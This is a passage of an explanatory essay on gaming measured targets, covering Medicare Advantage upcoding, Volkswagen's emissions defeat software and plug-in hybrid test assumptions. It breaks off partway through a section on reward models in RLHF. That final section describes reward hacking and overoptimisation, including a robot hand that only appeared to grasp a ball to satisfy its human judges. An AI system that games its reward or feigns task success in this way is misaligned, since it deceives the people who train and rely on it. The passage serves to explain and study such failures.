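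Favourable selection can arise even if nobody changes how they record diagnoses. Two men of the same age, both with diabetes, might have scores that predict a cost of $10,000 each. One dislikes doctors and would cost $8,000, while the other sees them often and would cost $12,000, so the prediction is right on average. If the first man joins a private plan and the second stays in traditional Medicare, Medicare pays the insurer $10,000 for a man who would have cost $8,000, and still spends $12,000 on the other. The total rises from $20,000 to $22,000. These people choose for themselves whether to join, and their reasons for joining are related to the error in their scores, whereas the authority chose the driving-test prizewinners by score.

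The men who stay in traditional Medicare also affect later payments, because CMS uses spending there to set both the weights and the county maximums. If only the second man remains in the data, men like him appear to cost $12,000, and CMS may pay the plan on that basis for the first man.

This may happen without any insurer intending it. People who don't use much care may mind a plan's restrictions less. But MedPAC also lists benefit designs that put off people who cost more than their scores predict, and an insurer could choose such a design deliberately.

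The $57 billion estimate is hard to verify. Traditional Medicare has spending records for people who switched to a private plan, but not for those who joined one as soon as they became eligible. MedPAC assumes that selection was the same in both groups once people are matched by the year they entered a private plan and whether they later died. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, which arrives at a different estimate, points out that any other difference between the groups that affects spending could change the result substantially.

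### Estimating the coding gap

Private plans could have higher average scores because they record more diagnoses or because their members are sicker. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, separated the two by looking at the average score of everybody in a market, including people in traditional Medicare. Extra coding raises that average, but people moving between programmes doesn't change it. Suppose that 1,000 people in one area would have an average score of 1.00 in traditional Medicare, and that the 300 healthiest, who would average 0.80, move to private plans. If the plans record diagnoses in the same way as traditional Medicare, the area's average stays at 1.00. If they inflate their members' scores by 10 per cent, it rises to 1.024.

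As private plans gained market share, the average risk scores of all seniors rose, and Geruso and Layton found that declining health did not explain the increase. They estimated that private plans produce risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. This estimate would be too high if private plans grew fastest where people were getting sicker for other reasons.

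Estimated upcoding was highest among insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as those owned by physicians, according to UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015). The insurer receives the money, but a doctor has to record the diagnosis. An insurer that owns the practice can more easily get the doctor to do so.

One of two other methods MedPAC has used, the demographic estimate of coding intensity, compares the average full risk score in private plans with that in traditional Medicare, then does the same for scores based on demographic details alone (MedPAC, 2023). If full scores are 8 per cent higher in private plans but demographic scores are 2 per cent lower, the coding gap is 1.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 10 per cent. The method assumes that people with the same demographic details are equally ill in both programmes. It understates the gap if plan members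 are healthier than similar people in traditional Medicare, and overstates it if they are sicker.

The other is a cohort method, which compares how quickly scores grow in the two programmes. MedPAC's *Estimating Medicare Advantage coding intensity and favorable selection* (2024) describes a revision that accounted for differences in eligibility for Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. The revision raised the estimated gap for 2021 from 10.8 to 13.2 per cent, so the estimate depends noticeably on which groups the researchers compare.

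Medical examinations can be used to audit diagnosis codes because insurers cannot edit the results. AJMC's *Similar Chronic Condition Rates in MA, FFS Beneficiaries Raise Concerns About Overpayments* (2025) summarises a study that used physical examinations and laboratory tests to measure five chronic conditions. Four of them were about equally common in private plans and traditional Medicare. The study covers only five conditions, but its results make it hard to attribute private plans' higher risk scores to sicker members.

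### The V28 revision

By law, CMS must reduce plan members' risk scores by at least 5.9 per cent to allow for extra coding. It can cut them by more but never has. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 scores before the cut were 14 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, so the minimum cut left an excess of about 7 per cent.

CMS has had more effect by changing the model. Version 28 (V28), phased in from 2024 to 2026, removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy to exploit (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, 2026). Many were only weakly related to how ill a person was. Insurers have no reason to look for codes that add nothing to the score. V28 also uses a newer diagnostic classification and 115 condition categories (Healthcare Economist, *Risk Adjustment and Incentives for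 Upcoding in Medicare*, 2024).

MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. It projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10 per cent too high, or about 4 per cent after the legal minimum cut. Total payments above traditional Medicare have also fallen. Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026) gives MedPAC's figures as 20 per cent in 2022, 21 in 2023, 18 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 14 in 2026.

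V28 lowered the gap most for the insurers that had coded most heavily. MedPAC (2026) grouped insurers by how far their scores exceeded those in traditional Medicare under the previous model:

| Coding gap under the previous model | Average change under V28 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% | −11.5 |
| Above 25% | −23.3 |

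The top group contained only 1.5 per cent of enrolment, and some insurers may have been in it because the old model happened to overestimate their gap. The first row is less encouraging because V28 lowered these insurers' scores by more than their whole gap, although they had hardly coded more than traditional Medicare. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, also found large differences between insurers when they applied both models to 2021 data. On average, risk scores were 5.8 per cent lower under V28.

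Plans kept offering extra benefits despite lower risk scores. MedPAC found that the rebates that fund these benefits reached a record average of $222 per member per month in 2026, because plans adjusted their bids.

### The dispute over what remains

Albanese and other officials at CMS published a much lower estimate in January 2026, in *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage*. They applied V28 to diagnoses from 2022 and, according to Adler and colleagues' summary, found that it would have roughly halved the coding gap, leaving 1.5 to 2 percentage points after the minimum cut. Buck (2026) cited this as evidence that MedPAC exaggerates, in *MedPAC*, a memorandum for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans.

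The two estimates are closer than they look. An excess of 1.5 to 2 per cent after a 5.9 per cent cut implies a gap of about 8 per cent before the cut, compared with MedPAC's 10 per cent. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic funder that supports tougher payment rules, notes that CMS found the same gap as MedPAC for 2022 when it used the same method. It adds that both CMS and MedPAC expect V28 to reduce coding intensity by around 8 per cent.

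Insurers' behaviour after 2022 therefore probably explains most of the difference between the CMS and MedPAC estimates. CMS assumed that this behaviour would not change. MedPAC started from scores in 2024, when V28 had taken only a third of its effect. The remaining two steps, of 2.9 points each, would reduce the gap from 14 per cent to about 8. MedPAC projects 10, which implies that it expects insurers to add about two points by other means. Adler and colleagues think the CMS analysis probably overstates the real effect of V28, because insurers and doctors can look for diagnoses that still count. Risk scores from 2026 should help to show whether it does.

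Insurers also use CMS's position to dismiss the whole overpayment. In 2025, when MedPAC's estimate was 20 per cent, *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare*, from the insurers' trade association AHIP, quoted CMS's view that the minimum cut "is sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns". AHIP argued that this cast doubt on whether moving members to traditional Medicare would save anything. But the CMS analysis covers only coding, not favourable selection. If CMS is right, MedPAC's $22 billion estimate for coding falls to perhaps $8 to $11 billion, and the total falls from $76 billion to roughly $62 to $65 billion. To show that there is no overpayment, insurers would also need to refute MedPAC's estimate of selection. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) defends both estimates as transparent and regularly reviewed.

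For 2027, CMS has also proposed excluding chart-review diagnoses that are not linked to a recorded visit. The agency's projections imply that its proposals would reduce the gap by 2.4 percentage points, according to Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*. That is less than the 4 per cent gap that MedPAC expects to remain in 2026. Brookings (2026) warns that the reduction would be smaller if insurers managed to report most of the excluded diagnoses another way, such as by having a doctor record them at a visit.

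### Why uneven coding does more damage

If every insurer inflated its scores by the same percentage, CMS could restore correct payments with a single cut. It can't do so when some inflate more than others. Suppose that all plans have equally ill members with a true average score of 1.00, and that CMS divides every reported score by 1.10, a cut of about 9 per cent:

| Insurers | Reported score | Score after the cut | Payment error |
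|---|---|---|---|
| All inflate by 10% | 1.10 | 1.00 | None |
| Half inflate by 20% | 1.20 | 1.09 | 9% too much |
| The other half don't inflate | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9% too little |

Reported scores average 1.10 in both cases, and Medicare spends the right total amount. But in the second case, it takes money from insurers that record diagnoses as traditional Medicare does and gives it to those that record more. Those insurers can then attract members with better dental cover or lower charges. If their share of members grows from 50 to 70 per cent, the average reported score rises to 1.14, and Medicare overspends by 3.6 per cent even though no insurer has changed its coding.

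The insurers that lose money can code more heavily themselves. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs* quotes MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran as saying that the system "creates irresistible incentives to play the game". If every insurer's coding inflation reached 20 per cent, a larger uniform cut would make payments accurate again, though insurers would still spend money searching for codes. Persistent differences between insurers are harder to correct because CMS would need to know how much each one inflates its coding.

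Coding gaps vary widely between plans. In 2024, 16 per cent of members were in plans whose gap was smaller than the 5.9 per cent cut, so the cut took too much from those plans. Eight insurers had average gaps above 20 per cent. After the cut, a plan with a 20 per cent gap still received about 13 per cent too much, while one with no gap received 5.9 per cent too little. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that 193 insurers received $33 billion in extra revenue from coding in 2021. UnitedHealth, the largest, received 42 per cent of that, whereas Kaiser's coding was close to traditional Medicare's.

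Such comparisons have to allow for some insurers having sicker members. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (Curto, Politzer and colleagues, 2025) did this using death rates, which are harder for insurers to manipulate than diagnoses. Using data from 2014, it too found that coding inflation varied across contracts.

### Giving the record less weight

Two papers by the economists Frankel and Kartik explain why variation in gaming matters so much. In their model, a person's record has two parts:

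record = natural level + *m* × *b* × gaming ability

The natural level is what the record would show if nothing depended on it. The payer wants the payment to match this level as closely as possible. It chooses *b*, the record's weight in the payment, while *m* measures how easy the record is to manipulate in general. A higher weight leads to more gaming. The original examples are search rankings and college admissions, but the model also fits an insurer that reports diagnoses.

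If all insurers are equally good at gaming diagnosis codes, the payer can subtract the amount that gaming adds and recover the natural level of coding exactly. If their ability varies, the payer can't tell whether a record with many codes belongs to a sick member or to an insurer that is good at finding codes. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that higher stakes make the record reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural level.

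Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, then ask which weight is best. They give an example in which natural level and gaming ability are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and *m* is 1. With a fixed sum added or subtracted to correct the average, their formula for the payer's average squared error is (1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴, which gives:

| How the payer chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
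|---|---|---|
| Ignores the record | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Minimises the error, allowing for gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, using the weight from ungamed data is no better than ignoring the record, even after correcting for average inflation. CMS similarly estimates weights in traditional Medicare and applies a uniform cut, although nobody has shown that gaming in Medicare is as severe as in the example.

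A payer that notices the problem can collect new data, rerun the regression and use the new weight. Gaming then changes, so the payer repeats this until the weight settles at 0.68, the best weight for predicting the natural level from the records people produce under it. Lowering the weight slightly makes predictions from those records only slightly worse, because errors barely change near their minimum. It also reduces gaming, which makes the records more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss. When the change in gaming is taken into account, the best weight is 0.59. Frankel and Kartik prove that this best weight is always below any positive weight at which re-estimation settles, whether or not good gamers tend to have high natural levels.

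The payer has to keep the lower weight of 0.59 even though, once everyone has responded to it, a regression on their records would give 0.74. Raising the weight to 0.74 would bring the gaming back.

Medicare could re-estimate the weights for diagnoses from private plans' records. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* compares weights from these records with those from traditional Medicare. Weights from plans' records would reflect how plans code, so a diagnosis that plans record for many mild cases would get a lower weight. But MedPAC considers these records incomplete, and they describe care under private plans, which is not the target.

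CMS can also reduce the weights selectively. Geruso told UT News that payment formulas should give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate, just as poverty weights can be chosen according to how easy each answer is to fake. V28 applied this idea to about 2,000 codes by reducing their weight to zero.

Lower weights can underpay insurers for covering sick people, which gives insurers a reason to avoid them. Risk scores were meant to solve this problem. If a member with a serious illness costs $10,000 more than average and CMS applies a weight of 0.59, the insurer receives only $5,900 of the extra cost. Frankel and Kartik's measure of error doesn't fully capture this drawback because it treats paying $4,000 too much and $4,000 too little as equally bad. The best weight for Medicare may therefore be higher than one chosen for accuracy alone.

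Other proposals try to reduce the differences in coding directly. MedPAC wants CMS to use two years of diagnoses instead of one, so that a chronic illness still counts if a doctor in traditional Medicare omits it one year. MedPAC would also exclude diagnoses from health risk assessments, then make a cut large enough to remove the rest of the average gap. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ranks contracts by coding intensity so that auditors can start with the heaviest coders. Audits could remove stroke codes that the records don't support, but not the codes for the 10 mild cases of heart failure, because those patients have the disease.

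## Laboratory tests of vehicle emissions

A carmaker can't edit the result of an exhaust test the way ambulance services edited their response times, because the regulator can repeat the test on its own equipment. Volkswagen nevertheless sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that passed the official test but emitted many times the limit on the road. The instruments were accurate, but the cars ran differently during the test. Carmakers have also found legal ways to do well on official tests, and for plug-in hybrids the gap between official and real emissions is still growing.

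### Why regulators use a fixed cycle

A regulator wants to know how much a car model will pollute over all the driving its owners do, perhaps 200,000 kilometres per car. But the regulator has to approve or reject the model before it goes on sale, when nobody can observe this yet. Emissions also depend on the driver, the traffic, the hills and the weather, so comparing one ordinary trip in each of two cars would not show which was cleaner.

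Laboratories usually test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American schedule takes about half an hour of driving. It starts with a cold engine, continues with a warm one, and repeats the opening speeds after a ten-minute pause. The European Environment Agency says Europe's test is designed to represent real driving and to "produce comparable results between vehicles".

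The features that make such a test repeatable also make it easy to recognise. The car follows a fixed, published schedule of speeds, and its wheels turn for half an hour while the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The notice said these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

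### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people running the project realised that they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat. Their software checked whether the car was following one of the published test schedules. If it was, the software kept emissions within the limits. Otherwise, it substantially reduced the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed.

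A carmaker gains from turning emissions controls down because they are a nuisance to run. One kind of system stores NOx in a trap and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Another injects a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that needs refilling. The controls can also wear out parts. Around 2012, hardware began to fail in some of Volkswagen's cars, and its engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also made it use the steering wheel's angle to recognise tests more reliably. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

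This kind of gaming requires very little of the carmaker, whereas a teacher who drills a class for a test has to spend hours on it. A car that covers 200,000 kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres an hour runs for 4,000 hours, and a half-hour test takes up about 0.01 per cent of that time. If the software can detect the test, the car has to run cleanly only during that half-hour, rather than whenever conditions resemble a test.

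### The road tests that exposed the cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over up to five routes in California. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, against a limit of 0.043:

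| Where measured | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, official schedule | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mountain road | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego streets | 1.48 | 0.68 | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. In the laboratory, both cars emitted about half the limit or less. On the road, Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and Vehicle B emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

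Several innocent explanations do not account for the gap between the road and laboratory results. The portable instrument's NOx readings were within roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the laboratory's, so instrument error could not have produced differences this large. The road runs started with a warm engine, which should have lowered their emissions, because Vehicle B's NOx emissions in the laboratory fell by 92 per cent between the cold start and the warm phase. None of the cars showed a fault code. Vehicle C, which came from another manufacturer, stayed close to the limit everywhere except on the mountain road, so a diesel car could meet the American standard in ordinary traffic.

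Three laboratory tests of Vehicle B gave an average of 0.016 with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem, because every repetition contained the same error. The road test worked as an audit because it measured the same pollutant when the car was not in test mode. An unrewarded test can audit schools' results in a similar way.

The measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Thompson and colleagues suggested that Vehicle B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject too little urea in order to delay refills. They accused nobody of cheating and limited their conclusions to the three cars. Regulators then tested the cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, employees who knew about the software answered with data and presentations that pointed to mechanical problems.

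Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation that month. DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges* reports that up to 11 million vehicles worldwide could have similar software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three U.S. felonies, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. These total about $20 billion, or $34,000 for each affected car in the United States.

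### Lower fuel use on paper

The gap between laboratory and road emissions of carbon dioxide can widen even without software that recognises the test. European law sets each carmaker a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars, as measured in the laboratory. Carbon dioxide emissions rise and fall with fuel use, so drivers' fuel records can be used to check the laboratory figures. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, a report for the ICCT, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) estimate that real emissions exceeded official ones by 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016.

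A constant gap between laboratory and road emissions, the same for every car, would do little harm, as with insurers that all inflate their codes equally. A growing gap means that some of the measured improvement doesn't occur on the road. Carmakers can legally widen the gap by choosing technology that suits the test schedule. For example, a system that switches off the engine at a standstill saves more fuel in a test with long stops than it does for someone who mostly uses motorways. Changes in traffic or air-conditioning use could also widen the gap, so it can't all be attributed to carmakers.

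From 2017 the European Union replaced its old test with a more realistic one, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). In records that drivers enter on a German website, the gap fell to about 11 or 12 per cent for cars registered from 2021 to 2023. New cars have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021. These cover far more drivers and show a larger gap:

| Year of registration | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Plug-in hybrids |
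|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The new test removed much of the gap for ordinary cars, though the gap is widening slightly again. The recent figures come from smaller samples. Meter data were available for 41 per cent of ordinary cars registered in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those registered in 2023, mainly because workshops read many of the meters and newer cars have had fewer workshop visits. If cars whose data arrive early are driven differently from the rest, that could distort the trend.

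Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28 per cent, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Among cars with a combustion engine, including plug-in hybrids, the official figure fell by 16 per cent and the real one by 1 per cent. Almost all of the real reduction therefore came from people buying fully electric cars.

### The assumed electric share of plug-in hybrids

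A plug-in hybrid has a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its emissions depend heavily on how often the owner does so, which no laboratory can measure before the car is sold. The procedure therefore tests the car with a charged battery and with an empty one, and combines the results:

official figure = *U* × emissions with a charged battery + (1 − *U*) × emissions with an empty one

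*U* is the utility factor, the share of driving that the rules assume people do on a charged battery. It rises with the car's electric range.

Suppose that a car emits nothing with a charged battery and 170 grams per kilometre (g/km) with an empty one. If *U* is 84 per cent, the official figure is 27 g/km. If people actually drive electrically 27 per cent of the time, the car emits 124 g/km. Particle's *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds* reports both shares from an analysis by T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport. The real average for cars registered in 2023 was higher, at 138 g/km, partly because the engine often starts when the car is supposed to be running on electricity.

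Under the formula, a larger battery also lowers the official figure, whether or not anybody charges it. In the example, raising *U* from 84 to 88 per cent cuts the figure by a quarter, from 27 to 20 g/km, but a car that is never plugged in still emits 170 g/km. T&E found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 had about 25 per cent more electric range than those registered in 2021, but emitted 5 per cent more on the road.

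The gap has since widened further. The European Environment Agency (2026) published fuel-meter data for 2024 on 3 September 2026. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* puts the official average for plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 at 24 g/km and the real average at 145 g/km, based on about 220,000 cars. The real average is only 14 per cent below the 169 g/km of conventional cars. T&E wants stricter rules, but the European Commission's first report on the fuel meters also found a gap, with real emissions 3.5 times the official figure for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*.

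Carmakers gain from the assumption because the official figure counts towards their targets. Plug-in hybrids made up 7.1 per cent of new cars in 2024, according to the European Environment Agency. Understating each one's emissions by 121 g/km lowered the official average for all new cars by nearly 9 g/km, to 106.7. For plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023, real emissions exceeded official ones by an average of 99 g/km, according to ICCT calculations reported in electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). At that rate, each car emits about 24 tonnes of uncounted carbon dioxide over 240,000 kilometres. The 840,000 plug-in hybrids that Europeans register each year would together emit 20 million tonnes if each were driven that distance.

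This result can occur without anyone deceiving a laboratory, because the test measures both modes correctly and the error comes from the assumption about drivers. Carmakers don't control whether their customers plug in, but they do decide how fast the car charges and how readily the engine starts. The current formula gives them little reason to improve either to reduce real emissions.

### What an English court counted as cheating

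In England, about 1.6 million people sued carmakers over vehicles made between 2012 and 2017. In a trial that opened in October 2025, the two sides disputed what separates a prohibited device from a permitted way of passing the test. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's summary of its judgment of 10 July 2026, records that the carmakers won on the central question and that the court rejected most of the main allegations.

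The claimants argued that emission controls should work about as well on the road as in the test. The court held that a device is a prohibited "defeat device" only if it senses some feature of the test and operates with the purpose of making the controls work better when it senses that feature. Both sides also accepted that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test, so high emissions on the road were not unlawful in themselves.

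The judge found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models, according to Leigh Day (2026), a firm representing claimants. She found none in the sampled Fords, Renaults or Nissans. The Mercedes device concerned engine coolant temperature, and an update had removed it by December 2015. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports her view that the device had not made the emission controls less effective. The Peugeot-Citroën device affected how some engines injected fuel.

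The court also considered a broader definition of a defeat device, in case a higher court prefers it. Under that definition, most allegations would still fail, but the court would have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer. Leigh Day says that the narrow definition puts Great Britain at odds with much of Europe. One argument for the narrow definition is that engineers have legitimate reasons to adjust an engine to temperature or load. But it also allows two cars to pollute equally on the road when only one is illegal, because only that one has a device intended to respond to the test.

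Even under a broader definition, claimants would have to prove that a device made the controls less effective. The judge thought that calculations from the design would usually not be enough without test data, and that no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. Outsiders can measure a gap between laboratory and road emissions much more easily than they can show its cause.

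Both sides have considered appeals. The carmakers have asked for more than £120 million in interim costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*). The judgment did allow individual owners to sue over a proven device, and the court scheduled a further trial on damages for October 2026. Mercedes argues that its customers suffered no losses (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

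### Tests on the road

When portable instruments measure emissions on the road, a car's software can't easily recognise the test from its speeds, because traffic and hills make every trip different. In September 2015 the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Less than six weeks later it issued Volkswagen a second notice of violation, for larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. The American settlement also required the company to test its cars with the type of portable equipment used to expose it.

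European officials had been working on road tests before the scandal. The ICCT (2014) gathered results from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. Most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the group drafting the road test that the European Union later added to its approval procedure.

Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests. In the West Virginia study, Vehicle A emitted 0.41 g/km of NOx on one highway run and 0.81 g/km on the next, which included rush-hour traffic and a cycle that cleaned the car's soot filter. Even with that much variation, a road test can easily identify a car that emits 15 times the limit, but a car that exceeds the limit by 30 per cent could pass or fail by luck. If the regulator allows a margin above the limit to protect honest makers, other makers can design cars that emit up to that margin.

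Results also depend on the route. Vehicle B met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on, so it would have passed a test confined to those conditions. Vehicle C stayed near the limit in cities but emitted about ten times as much on the mountain road. Any legal test has to specify which temperatures, altitudes and driving styles count, and a maker can turn down the emission controls outside those conditions. However, the maker gains less this way than by recognising a single test schedule, because the car has to run cleanly throughout the specified range.

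### Meters in customers' cars

Fuel meters record all of a car's driving, so there is no separate test for the car's software to detect. They provided data on about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023, compared with three cars in the American road study. But the meters record fuel and electricity use, not NOx, so they would not have revealed Volkswagen's cheating. Inspectors also need the owner's consent to read them. From 29 November 2026, new models will have to send their readings to the manufacturer wirelessly, which should make the samples larger and more current.

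Regulators are already using the data to correct the utility factor. A first correction took effect in stages in 2025 and 2026, and a second is scheduled for 2027. T&E reports that carmakers are lobbying to cancel the second, and that EU governments are expected to debate it on 12 October 2026 and the European Parliament to vote in November. A lower factor would bring official figures closer to real ones on average, but it would not reward a carmaker whose customers charge more often than drivers of other cars with the same electric range. Medicare's uniform cut similarly penalises insurers that don't inflate their codes.

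The Commission also has to assess a mechanism that, from 2030, would adjust each maker's results if its gap grows. Díaz and colleagues think it could start in 2027. Because the mechanism corrects only growth in the gap, a maker that begins with a large gap could keep the advantage. A maker would even gain from having a large gap in the regulator's baseline year, like the Soviet factory manager who held back output to keep next year's target low.

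Attaching penalties to the meter's readings would also give carmakers a reason to game them. The ICCT's *Avoiding a gap between certified and real-world CO2 emissions*, a study of trucks, found that the on-board signal underestimated fuel consumption by about 3.5 per cent compared with a separate flow meter. Only the manufacturers could see how the truck's computer produced that signal. Approval rules require carmakers to demonstrate that their meters are accurate, but a regulator that relies on the readings will still need to check some vehicles with its own instruments.

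## Reward models trained on human judgements

No instrument can measure the quality of a chatbot's answer, so companies ask people which of two answers they prefer. They train a program called a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model, the program that writes the answers, so that its answers score highly. Researchers can repeat this process with different amounts of optimisation, which they can't do with a school system, so they have been able to plot how the target (answer quality) changes as the proxy (the reward model's score) rises. Often the target improves at first and then gets worse.

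### From comparisons to a score

By this stage, a language model has already learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives every answer a number, and a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the numbers into a prediction:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

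If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that A is chosen is 73 per cent, and if it scores three points more, 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

The reward model can then score far more answers than any company could pay people to read. One way to use it is best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This is pure selection, like giving a prize to the top scorers in the driving test. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective:

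average score − λ × divergence from the starting model

The developer chooses λ, the weight of a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it began.

### Two gaps between quality and score

The target is a good answer, but the score is a prediction of which answers raters prefer. Raters may prefer a worse answer (the preference gap), and the reward model may predict their preferences wrongly (the prediction gap).

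In one example of the preference gap, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp a ball. It learned only to appear to grasp the ball, because that was enough to satisfy the people judging it. A similar problem arises when people rating written answers can't check a claim and choose the answer that sounds more confident.

The prediction gap arises because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons. If longer answers in the training data were usually better because they contained more information, the reward model may learn to favour length itself. It will then still predict most choices between ordinary answers correctly, but it will also give high scores to long answers that contain little information.

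More comparisons can narrow the prediction gap, but they narrow the preference gap much less, because a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

To plot the effect of optimisation, most researchers measure how much has taken place by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new language model and the starting model. For each answer the new model might give, they divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new model's answers.

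Suppose a model answers a question politely half the time and bluntly half the time, and training raises the polite share to 90 per cent. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 using natural logarithms. If the new model is always polite, the divergence is 0.69. If the new model always gives one particular answer that the old model gave once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.9.

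The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of 1.4, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many answers.

### The curve that rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the curve at OpenAI. Comparing the reward model's scores with people's actual preferences would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimised a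 language model against each one.

At first, both the smaller model's score and the gold score rose. With further optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. They define *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and fit a curve for each method:

gold reward under best-of-n sampling = *d*(α − β*d*)

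gold reward under reinforcement learning = *d*(α − β log *d*)

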